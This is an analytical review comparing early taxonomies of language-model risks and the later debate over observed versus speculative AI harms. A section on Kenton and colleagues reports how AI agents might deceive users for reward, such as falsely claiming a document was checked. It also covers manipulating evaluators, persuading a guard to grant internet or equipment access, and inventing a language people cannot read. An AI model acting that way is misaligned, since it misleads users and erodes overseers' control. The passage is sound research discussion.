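S is the net social and environmental benefit, C the damage from carbon emissions, E the cost of energy, and O other environmental effects, such as pollution from chip factories. For C, they cite an official US estimate of up to $105 per metric ton of carbon dioxide. They also estimate that BERT, a Google language model, uses less energy overall than separately trained models only if people adapt it to about 80 tasks. The formula has no term for misuse, which could be counted only by subtracting it from S. Researchers can measure electricity use, but nobody in 2021 could have put a credible dollar value on the harm from misuse.

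### How a language agent might go wrong by accident

Weidinger and colleagues referred readers to the third document, *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), for longer-term dangers. Kenton and colleagues challenge the suggestion, made in a 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning, that systems limited to speech or recommendations could do relatively little harm. They focus on unintended harm and trace it to misspecification, the gap between what designers want and what they build.

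Misspecification can arise in the training data. A model that learns from web pages will learn their errors and prejudices, and filtering removes only some of these. It can also arise in the training method. In a comparison of two methods for learning from rewards, only one produced a system that ignored the possibility of human interruption, so a designer could get the wrong behaviour by choosing the wrong method. Designers may also fail to specify what a system should do in situations unlike its training. When a tester asked GPT-3 nonsense questions, it gave nonsense answers instead of objecting.

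Deception is one possible result. Kenton and colleagues adapt a definition from research on animal signals, under which an agent deceives a person if three conditions hold:

1. The person registers something, Y, from the agent. Y may be the agent's silence.
2. The person responds in a way that benefits the agent and would be appropriate if Y meant that X is true.
3. X is false.

Suppose an agent's training rewards it for high ratings from users. It falsely reports that it has checked a document, and the user gives it a high rating. The report is Y, the claim that the document has been checked is X, and the benefit is the reward. If the false report had earned the agent nothing, Kenton and colleagues would call it an error. They draw this distinction because designers cannot eliminate every error but can change what a system gains by saying false things. The definition does not require the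 agent to intend anything, so it can be applied to systems whose intentions, if any, nobody can establish. It is narrower than the usage in the DeepMind taxonomy, which counts any false belief that a model causes as deception.

The definition of manipulation is similar. The person again responds in a way that benefits the agent, but because the agent has bypassed their reasoning, given them a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or put them under pressure. Kenton and colleagues concede that this definition is very broad and could cover a story that plays on the reader's emotions. They warn in particular that an agent might manipulate people into giving it better feedback, or persuade the person guarding it to let it use the internet or control physical equipment.

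This second danger is the closest any of the three documents comes to describing how a text-only system could escape its limits. A model that can only write might talk someone into giving it the means to act. Kenton and colleagues offer no experiment in which this happened, only evidence of a milder problem, in which systems exploit flaws in how people score them. A summarising system trained on human preferences ended up with high marks from the automatic scorer that stood in for human judges, but low marks from people. The negotiating agents that Lewis and colleagues trained in 2017 got better results by inventing a language that people couldn't understand.

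They also acknowledge the limits of the remedies. One proposal has two agents debate in front of a human judge, in the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. But the agents are rewarded for convincing the judge, and a simple lie is sometimes more convincing than a complicated truth. On balance, Kenton and colleagues still prefer agents that can debate.

Kenton and colleagues mention weapons in a single sentence of a section on harmful content. They warn that language agents might tell people how to build a weapon or avoid tax, but they name no type of weapon and cite no source. The rest of the section reviews ways to measure and reduce harmful output, including a dataset for detecting stereotypes and another that pairs prompts with toxicity scores. None of these methods would show whether a model could explain how to make a weapon.

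Nine months later, Weidinger and colleagues used tax avoidance as an example of an information hazard and did not mention instructions for making weapons, although the two texts shared authors. They may have cut the weapons example deliberately or not thought of it again.

### Following the references

Weidinger and colleagues deferred long-term risks, such as an AI system escaping human control, to other research, citing two works. The older, *Thinking inside the box* by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), is about an "Oracle AI", a hypothetical system that only answers questions. Kenton and colleagues describe this system as running on an isolated computer, with read-only access to background information and at least human-level intelligence. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that it would be safer than an unrestricted AI but still dangerous. Their paper came out eight years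 before GPT-3, and no language model of 2021 had the general intelligence it assumes.

The other work is the paper by Kenton and colleagues, which builds on the Oracle study but drops the assumption of human-level intelligence so that the analysis can cover existing systems as well as future ones. The reference therefore does lead to a discussion of this risk for language models, though a short one. It covers the persuaded guard in a few sentences, and Kenton and colleagues report that nobody had yet studied how to measure or prevent manipulation by language agents in particular.

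Readers who want to know about deliberate misuse, including help with weapons, are served worse. Kenton and colleagues exclude malicious use from their paper and cite Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. That report was the kind of specialist work that deferral relies on. Its 26 authors included people from OpenAI, university centres on catastrophic risk, a think tank on national security and the computer security company Endgame. Two of them, Brundage and Clark, later helped write the summary of the GPT-3 workshop. But the report was published in February 2018, a year before GPT-2 and more than two years before GPT-3, so it could not cover what those models could do for an attacker. The Stanford section on misuse cites the same report for the general point that AI makes harmful attacks easier to carry out.

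### Whether the division of labour was sound

There is a good case for leaving a risk to specialists. Kenton and colleagues needed about two pages to define deception and defend their definition, and a taxonomy with 21 entries has no room for that. Separate papers can also keep separate standards of evidence. If a list puts measured bias next to a hypothetical superintelligence, readers may think both are equally well established, or doubt the whole list. Kenton and colleagues saw their paper as complementing the workshop summary and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, and researchers who read all three would have had a fairly broad picture of the risks.

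But many people who use a taxonomy do not read the papers around it, and the guide at the front of the 2021 DeepMind report makes this more likely. The first of its six suggested ways to read the report takes one minute and covers the summary table of risks. A ten-minute version adds the abstract, the bold passages and a skim of the directions for future research. For people who work on language models, the guide suggests the bold text in the entries and the risks closest to their own work. It recommends the introduction, where Weidinger and colleagues explain what they left out and where to read about it, only to readers with no background in the subject. An engineer who followed the guide would therefore miss the reference to Kenton and colleagues for long-term risks.

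Deferring a subject to other work also relies on some specialist having taken it on. In 2021, specialists had taken on deception and loss of control. They had partly taken on malware, since OpenAI's researchers had just published a hazard analysis of their code model, which the taxonomy cites. No specialist seems to have taken on help with making weapons. The Stanford security team studied attacks on models, the misuse team studied deceptive content, and Kenton and colleagues studied accidents. Each choice was reasonable, but none of these subjects covers a person who deliberately uses a model to make a weapon.

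A single volume solves the first of these problems better than a set of companion papers. Bommasani and colleagues summarise every section in their introduction, so a reader who stops there still learns that future models might deceive people or plan strategically. Weidinger and colleagues could have done something similar by adding a row to their summary table that named the excluded risks and the works that discuss them. Neither a summary nor an extra row helps with a subject that nobody has covered, and none of the 26 Stanford sections has cyberattack or weapons as its main subject.

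## Two lists that left these risks out

Two of the early lists have no entry for cyberattack, weapons or AI systems that take harmful actions nobody directed. They are the "Stochastic Parrots" paper of March 2021, on the risks of ever larger language models, and the October 2022 taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues, which covers algorithmic systems of every kind, from search engines to speech recognition. The two gaps need separate explanations because "Stochastic Parrots" is an argument about language, while the taxonomy is a survey of what other researchers had written about harm.

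### The costs of size

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asks whether language models can be too big. BERT, from 2019, had 340 million parameters and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text, while Switch-C, from 2021, had 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 745 gigabytes. The paper looks for harms that come with this growth, which narrows its list.

The first is environmental. The paper cites an estimate that an automated search for the best design of one model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. With the same technique, a gain of 0.1 on a standard score for English-to-German translation cost about $150,000 in computing. Bender and colleagues care most about who bears the environmental harm. The Maldives may be under water by 2100, yet nobody builds comparable models for its language,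 Dhivehi.

Second, they argue that a huge collection of text is not necessarily representative. GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can make this worse. Developers cleaned one large dataset by discarding every page that contained any of about 400 banned words, most of them about sex. This removed pornography but also pages written by and for LGBTQ people. Bender and colleagues recommend collecting only as much text as developers can document.

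They also point out a weakness in tests for bias. An auditor has to decide in advance which social groups to check, and most start from categories in US law, such as race and gender, so they may miss groups that matter elsewhere. Any list of risks, including theirs, has the same weakness, because its writers can only assess the dangers they think to look for.

The third argument gave the paper its title. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings words together according to how they combined in its training data, without reference to meaning. People are used to language from someone who meant something by it, so they read meaning into the output. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Bender and colleagues expect larger models to make such errors harder to spot, because a long, fluent passage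 gives readers fewer clues that something is wrong.

### Recruiters and tax advice

Bender and colleagues discuss deliberate misuse in about a paragraph. Some of the misuse is mundane, such as services that write students' term papers. The serious example comes from McGuffie and Newhouse, who showed in 2020 that GPT-3 could write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist. An extremist group could fill a message board with such posts, so that a visitor feels surrounded by people who agree. This would harm visitors who are drawn in, and would probably do more harm to the people whom recruits later attack. The paper therefore considers lethal violence, but the model's only contribution to it is persuasion.

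Bender and colleagues also discuss people who ask a model for "dangerous knowledge", using advice on avoiding tax as their example. They assume that these users know the answers are unreliable and treat them as clues to what the training data contains, which they use to improve their own searches. Someone trying to make a nerve agent could do the same, but the paper doesn't mention this. Kenton and colleagues, writing in the same month, put tax avoidance beside instructions for building a weapon.

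A search of the full text finds no mention of malware, attacks on computer networks, or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The only military material is a sample of GPT-3's output about the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary company, included to show how coherent the model's text can seem. The paper also doesn't refer readers to other work on these dangers.

Bender and colleagues warn of "extreme harms" in their conclusion, but from applications that convincingly imitate people. They ask researchers to investigate "dual use", giving the example of a language model that improves captions for deaf people but can also be used to flood the internet with synthetic text. They also recommend the "pre-mortem", an exercise in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to the causes. This method could have identified some of the risks missing from the paper's list. A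 team that used it for a coding assistant, for example, might well have thought of malware.

According to ENN's *Large computer language models carry environmental social risks*, Bender called the paper the first exhaustive review of the literature on the risks of fast-growing language technology. In early 2021, that literature included very little on language models and cyberattack.

### What follows if a model understands nothing

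Bender and colleagues hold that these models do not understand language. Training data contains only the form of language, so a model that does well on a comprehension test has found patterns in the wording. It has no intention to communicate and no model of the world or of its reader.

Most of the harms in the paper depend on this gap between what a text seems to be and what it is. They require someone to take the output seriously, such as a police officer who trusts a translation, a lonely visitor to a message board, or a reader who absorbs a stereotype. The main exception is leaked personal data, where the model repeats something true from its training text.

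On this view, weapons, cyberattack and autonomous AI look like remote risks. A system that only imitates the form of expert writing seems unlikely to solve a problem that experts find hard, and a system without intentions seems to have no aims to pursue against anyone's wishes. Bender and colleagues don't draw either conclusion, but someone who shared their view would have had little reason to list these risks.

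Still, a lack of understanding doesn't rule these harms out. A computer runs a program whether or not its writer understood it, so malicious code can do damage without misleading any reader. As the tax example shows, a clue can help the person who receives it even if its source understands nothing. Under the definition Kenton and colleagues proposed, an agent can also deceive people without intending to. The view that models understand nothing makes these harms seem less likely, because it suggests a limit on what models will learn to do.

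The timing also matters, because "Stochastic Parrots" came out four months before OpenAI's researchers published their hazard analysis of a coding model in July 2021. The summary of the GPT-3 workshop had already listed writing code among the model's abilities, but nobody had yet sold a widely used coding assistant based on it. "Stochastic Parrots" gives no reason for leaving these dangers out, though its listed authors later defended a focus on present harms in a public statement.

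### How Shelby and colleagues built their list

Shelby and colleagues studied how computing researchers think about harm. They conducted a six-step scoping review, a structured search that maps which topics a literature covers.

1. Between February and July 2022 they searched the ACM Guide to Computing Literature, a large database of computing research, for eight terms, all containing the word "harm". Three of them were "algorithmic harm", "allocative harm" and "representational harm". In four others the word followed "sociotechnical", "AI", "ML" or "data", and the last was for taxonomies of harm. The search produced 118 papers, or 85 without duplicates.
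2. They followed the citations in those papers and searched the publications of professional bodies and non-profit organisations, which added 125 items.
3. They removed 38 items that were off the subject or had no full text available, which left 172.
4. Two researchers read the texts independently and recorded how each one described harm. A new kind of harm received a new code, and they continued until further reading produced no new themes.
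5. They grouped the codes. Where one term dominated a group, judged by how often the literature used it, that term became the category. They repeated the grouping three times.
6. They tried out the result on product managers, software engineers, researchers who study users, and a group of ethicists and social scientists.

The first step favours research on bias, which is where the terms "allocative" and "representational" harm come from. The bibliography includes a 2017 paper by Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach that has both in its title. Someone writing about malware is more likely to use words such as "attack", "threat", "vulnerability" or "misuse". Their paper could enter the review only if it also contained one of the eight terms, or if a paper already in the collection cited it.

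This also affects one of Shelby and colleagues' main findings, that researchers largely agree on how to define representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms. Some agreement on the first two was to be expected, because the search selected papers that used those words. Agreement on the third is better evidence, because "quality of service" was not a search term.

Search terms cannot explain the whole gap, however, because Shelby and colleagues cited works that discuss cyberattack and still did not make it a category. Their bibliography includes the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI by Brundage and colleagues, the conference version of the DeepMind taxonomy, and a 2018 taxonomy of the harm that cyberattacks do. They cite the DeepMind taxonomy on exclusionary language, artists' lost income and environmental damage, but not on malicious code.

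Part of the reason is how they sorted harms. They criticise lists of system failures for rarely helping a practitioner see who or what gets hurt, and organise their own list around the people and institutions affected. They cite the cyberattack taxonomy in the same way, for damage to a nation's institutions and services. Under their scheme, an attack that shut down a hospital's computers would appear as physical harm to patients, financial loss and perhaps a breach of privacy, but the attack itself would have no entry. This works well for recording what victims suffered, but it leaves out how the attacker got in, which a security team needs to know.

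### What the five types contain

| Type of harm | Sub-types | Example | Nearest material on weapons, cyberattack or autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | Stereotyping, demeaning, erasing or alienating groups; denying self-identification; treating social categories as natural | More online ads with the word "arrest" beside names common among Black people | None |
| Allocative | Lost opportunities; economic loss | Housing ads that some ethnic groups never see | None |
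| Quality-of-service | Alienation; extra effort; loss of benefits | Speech recognition that gets 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers | None |
| Interpersonal | Loss of agency; technology-facilitated violence; damage to health; privacy violations | A man who controls his former partner's car through an app | Break-ins to personal accounts; collisions |
| Societal | Damage to information, culture, politics, the economy and the environment | Sudden market crashes caused by trading algorithms | "Weapons of war"; failures of financial systems |

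The interpersonal category includes something close to cyberattack. Under "technology-facilitated violence", Shelby and colleagues describe abusers who get into a partner's accounts, impersonate them or lock them out of devices at home. Some of this would count as cyberattack under the definition Bengio and colleagues use. But the attacker is usually someone the victim knows, and needs no AI model to write code or find flaws. The research behind this category is about stalking and domestic abuse.

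Shelby and colleagues say even less about autonomy risk. The closest they come is a passage on health that mentions "safety failures involving algorithms" and gives collisions as the example. A car that hits someone because its software failed causes harm that nobody directed. They don't discuss systems that plan or resist correction, and their heading on loss of agency or control concerns human autonomy.

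Shelby and colleagues mention weapons in their section on political and civic harms. In the version published in 2023, they write that algorithmic systems may destabilise governments, erode human rights and "be used as weapons of war", citing a 2021 typology of AI in politics. They cover military use only in passing and leave out help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In a survey of earlier work, they mention cyberattack as the subject of other people's taxonomies. They barely defer to those taxonomies, if at all, because they go on to say that such specialised lists are hard to apply to a wide range of systems.

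All this has to be judged in light of the taxonomy's breadth. A taxonomy that also covers advertising, image search and credit decisions will draw much of its material from systems that cannot write code or answer questions about chemistry. Language models were a small part of the subject in 2022, and most of the studies available to Shelby and colleagues concerned products already in use.

They acknowledge that their sources are mostly academic, in English and Western in outlook, and that researchers may not have recognised or described many kinds of harm. They warn that a taxonomy can divert attention from other harms, and that it would be a mistake to treat theirs as final or complete. They also say that someone trying to anticipate harm from code generation, the technology behind the DeepMind entry on malware, may find little earlier research to consult. Even a careful review of past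 research is weakest where a technology is new.

### Two literatures with few links

A search that starts in one research community will reach another only if the two cite each other or share a vocabulary. Two later studies suggest that the AI ethics and AI safety research communities have had limited contact. Broadly, AI ethics researchers study fairness, accountability and the social effects of existing systems, while AI safety researchers study how to keep increasingly capable systems under control.

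In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. Kasirzadeh had earlier helped write the DeepMind taxonomy. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings since 2018 of two conferences, one of which is FAccT, where both "Stochastic Parrots" and the shorter DeepMind taxonomy appeared. Safety research has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended an existing collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They included preprints because much safety research first appears that way or in blog posts, which is another reason a search that begins in a database of computing publications could miss it.

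They then had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engages with the other field's positions, and again on how far it combines the concerns of both fields. From these scores, they classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengaged". Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to their own agenda, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 attacked the other side.

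A paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, so a low score isn't necessarily a sign of hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a study of errors in speech recognition has no obvious reason to discuss runaway AI. The figure does show that a reader who starts with a typical paper in either field will learn little about the other.

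The two fields also differ in subject. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that ethics papers have long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while safety papers mostly try to anticipate risks from what AI systems can do. Both raise concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. To classify the risks, one of the two researchers read only each paper's title and abstract and assigned up to three categories. This method is reasonable for finding a paper's main subject, but it could easily miss brief mentions, such as the 75 words on malicious code in the shorter DeepMind taxonomy.

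In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) looked at who writes papers together. They selected 6,442 papers from 102,329 at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, using 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a language model to check the matches. They labelled a paper "pure" if it matched keywords from only one field, and "mixed" otherwise. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed.

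They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper, and 83.1% of the links joined people in the same category. The separation was weaker when they shuffled the category labels at random or rewired the links while keeping each author's number of links the same. The links between the fields depend on few people and papers. About 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of these links, and removing the 400 best-connected authors raises the share of links within a category to 90.7%.

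In their own data, however, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had matched keywords from both fields. So about half of the more regular authors had touched on both vocabularies, even if they seldom wrote with people from the other field. Sorting papers by keyword also creates a problem similar to the one in the scoping review. If researchers in the two fields use different words for the same danger, the fields will look further apart than they are.

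These studies make it plausible, but do not prove, that Shelby and colleagues missed some safety research because their search began elsewhere. Roytburg and Miller chose to study co-authorship rather than citation, whereas a scoping review finds papers by following citations. Both studies also pool several years, including the period after ChatGPT when public arguments between the two camps grew louder, so 95.4% and 83.1% are not figures for 2021. Neither study set out to cover biosecurity, and even a review that drew equally on ethics and safety might have included nobody who knew how hard it is to make a pathogen.

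An average also doesn't show what particular writers knew. The DeepMind taxonomy appeared at an ethics conference, but Kenton and others who worked on AI safety helped write it. Shelby and colleagues cite a 2019 article, "Bridging Near- and Long-term Concerns about AI", though only on technological unemployment. Bender and colleagues thank Miles Brundage and Jack Clark for comments on "Stochastic Parrots". Both had helped write the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which covers cyberattack, so a lack of contact with people who had written about the subject does not explain its absence from the paper.

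## The case for starting from observed harms

The lists that left out weapons, cyberattack and autonomous AI look less like failures if a list of harms should begin with what has already happened to people. Critics of the focus on AI catastrophe have defended that principle by arguing that priorities should be based on evidence, that people already harmed have the first claim to attention, that speculative dangers are hard to measure or reduce, and that warnings of future disaster serve AI companies' interests. They made most of these arguments in the disputes that followed ChatGPT's release, so the arguments can be used to justify the early lists but not to explain why their writers chose as they did.

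### What OpenAI met in two years of deployment

A team testing a model has limited time, and it can do much more with a documented harm than with a forecast, which may be wrong. A documented harm provides cases to test against, people who can describe the damage, and a way to tell whether a remedy worked.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) is the best evidence from the period on how accurate forecasts of misuse were. It was published between the two versions of the DeepMind taxonomy and covers the period from June 2020, when OpenAI first let outside developers build on its models through an online interface. One of its eight authors was Miles Brundage, first author of the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI.

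OpenAI first aimed its rules and detection tools at the dangers that research had predicted, including misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its coding model. It later stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than propaganda. The company had not anticipated some of this misuse, and had not expected other kinds to be so common. Its examples are spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

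At least one early defence targeted the wrong kind of content. Past propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output. A pilot study then showed that the cap had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules. The company came to think that short posts that amplify misleading content or draw people to it might be the greater risk.

This supports putting evidence first. OpenAI could see more of how people used GPT-3 than any outside researcher could, and its forecast was still partly wrong. It had also tuned its detection to propaganda and malware, which should have made those easier to find than medical spam. Racist role-play is close to the toxic language that the early lists discussed at length.

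The evidence has limits, though. GPT-3 and Codex were weak by later standards, so a lack of serious attacks might only show that the tools were not yet useful enough to attackers. OpenAI had published its Codex paper only in July 2021, which left less than a year to watch for malware. The account covers one provider and gives no figures for each kind of misuse or for how many people tried to write malware. It also covers only the misuse OpenAI detected, and a harmful program requested one function at a time may look like ordinary work, whereas racist role-play is obvious. OpenAI asked what kinds of incident it might still be failing to detect.

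The account also points to a weakness in the approach it seems to support: a list that starts from observed harms depends on what companies disclose and on how quickly researchers notice. In June 2022, the conference version of the DeepMind taxonomy still classed fraud and scams as an anticipated risk, three months after OpenAI had reported medical spam from real users.

Later forecasts did no better on the social effects of AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised, while "AI psychosis", a harmful effect of chatbots that flatter their users, surprised most observers. They add that one forecaster's 2021 predictions about the technology proved strikingly accurate, but his predictions about society did not. These examples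 count against confident forecasts, but also against relying only on past harms, because a record of past harms would not have included AI psychosis either. If technical abilities are easier to predict than social effects, a forecast that models would learn to write malware deserves more trust than a forecast of what malware would do to society.

### People already harmed

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed it. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", whose listed authors rejected the letter three days later.

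Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agree with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify machine-made media, but object to its emphasis on imagined "powerful digital minds". They write that the letter addresses none of the harms already under way: companies exploit workers and take data on a huge scale, synthetic media reproduce oppression and damage the supply of information, and power is becoming concentrated in a few hands. They want laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce.

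They also say that the people who decide should include immigrants who face automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering model output, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills. They do not want to leave the decision to technology executives, or to academics who depend on Silicon Valley for money. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

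This is an argument about justice, so a better forecast would not refute it. Someone whom an automated system has wronged can demand redress today, while no one can be sure who the victims of a future attack would be. But a claim to redress does not settle which harms a taxonomy should include. Including malware would disadvantage an injured worker only if attention to one danger reduced attention to the other, and that needs separate evidence.

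The statement also applies less to cyberattack and weapons than to autonomous AI. Gebru and colleagues dismiss hypothetical minds, but they don't mention malware or weapons, and a criminal can misuse a coding tool that has no mind. The early lists also followed the principle inconsistently. The DeepMind taxonomy left out the poor working conditions of people who label data, one of the harms that Gebru and colleagues care most about.

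### Risks that nobody can measure

Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest version of the argument from measurement in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to take decades to transform society because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They think people can remain in control of it without drastic policies.

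They call a risk "speculative" if nobody knows whether its true level is zero and further research could settle the question. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and more measurements then resolved the doubt. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because the uncertainty comes from how events will unfold, and more observation is unlikely to remove it.

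By this definition, Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI does disastrous things that its makers and users never intended, by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They doubt such a system would ever gain power. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, entrenched discrimination, job losses, inequality, surveillance and concentrated power matter far more than catastrophe.

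They also distrust estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. There is no record of similar events or precise model for AI catastrophe, so estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. A cost-benefit analysis that multiplies such an estimate by the size of the loss is no better founded than the estimate itself.

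They call the risk of bioweapons real, but no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because the information is already widely available online and controls on materials and equipment work whether or not the attacker used AI. In computer security, they expect automated searches for flaws to help defenders more than attackers, since defenders can search their own systems first. They set aside military AI as a separate concern.

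Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning about remedies could justify a short entry on malware. If an attacker asks a model for a persuasive email, the model cannot distinguish phishing from marketing, so training it to refuse would either block honest users or fail to stop the attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on email filters, safer browsers and staff training. On this view, language-model developers can do little about the problem, so an entry in a taxonomy written for them would accomplish little.

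That argument would remove too much from the early lists. A biased hiring tool also harms people through an employer's decisions, and part of the remedy is to change the employer's procedures, yet sociotechnical lists include such harms.

Calling a risk speculative doesn't justify ignoring it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make gathering evidence a main goal of AI policy, and they complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use AI. The DeepMind taxonomy also called for further analysis of the risks it listed as anticipated. A taxonomy that omits cyberattack doesn't prompt researchers to study it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore supports listing such risks as "anticipated" much better than it supports leaving them out.

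Narayanan and Kapoor have since developed their views in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They are responding to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepts their account of the economy but thinks the dangers of AI justify extraordinary restrictions. They argue that a restriction based on anticipated harm needs a stronger justification than one based on demonstrated harm. When worms spread across the early internet and caused billions of dollars in damage, they write, the answer was better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, rather than limits on who could use a computer.

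But they also concede points that matter for the early lists. Attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption protects the labour market but not computer networks. They say AI might upset the balance between attack and defence, and they consider schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk. They still prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, partly because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones.

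In July 2026, Narayanan (2026) qualified the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?*, telling a machine-learning conference that it holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI systems that improve themselves. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation that will measure, among other things, progress towards such self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote, which suggested that the agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. Prominent defenders of evidence-first policy are thus collecting evidence on a danger that the DeepMind taxonomy of 2021 would have placed outside its scope.

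### Whom the warnings serve

Gebru and colleagues think that talk of powerful minds helps the companies that sell AI by making their products sound more capable than they are, so that people trust them too readily. They think it also makes the machine seem responsible for what it does, when its builders are responsible. An opinion article in Undark adds that American policymakers who believe AI could end human existence may conclude that they must not let too little investment or too much regulation put the United States behind China.

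Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned this criticism into explicit premises. Talk of existential risk, by which they mean the risk of human extinction, supposedly has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves.
- It lets companies turn public discussion towards the future.
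- It leads politicians to focus their proposals on future systems.

If it does all this, the argument concludes, it distracts from the real harms of today.

Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the first effect is real. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the funding and the worry. Even if fear had attracted investment, some of that money could have paid for work on present harms. Many executives did sign a well-known 2023 statement on extinction, but so did academics, politicians and others who do not share their interests. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so critics of that letter may not accept the verdict as neutral, but the point about missing evidence for cause and effect still holds.

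It is reasonable to suspect companies' warnings about their own models, but a warning that serves a company's commercial interest can still be true. The DeepMind entry on malware relied on a forecast by Copilot's developers, who had a commercial interest in making their tool seem powerful but also knew it best. If the entry had discounted everything companies said about their models, it would have had almost nothing on malicious code.

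### Testing whether one concern crowds out the other

Much of this criticism rests on the idea that attention is scarce. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* states explicitly that people and institutions can attend to only so much, and that they take cues from one another about what matters. But "attention" may mean public concern, research money or policymakers' time, and a finding about one does not carry over to the others.

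The most careful test has been of public concern. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender and registered their hypotheses in advance.

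Participants in the main treatment groups each read five headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be, though not every study used all three measures.

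The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the crowding-out claim were right, the headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The table gives the effects on those ratings. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

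| Study | What participants rated about immediate harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
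| 3 | Impact | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes is negative. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk expected immediate harms to have a smaller impact, but the result fell just short of statistical significance at the 0.05 level. The decrease did not recur in the third and largest study, which the researchers ran partly to check the first two. Participants in that study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. No outside team appears to have published a replication.

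Hoes and Gilardi therefore give good evidence against a simple version of the claim, that a few alarming headlines make people care less about bias. They do not test the effect of years of such coverage. The ratings in the table also do not require participants to choose between the two kinds of danger, since they can rate both nine out of ten, whereas newspapers and legislatures have to choose because their space and time are limited.

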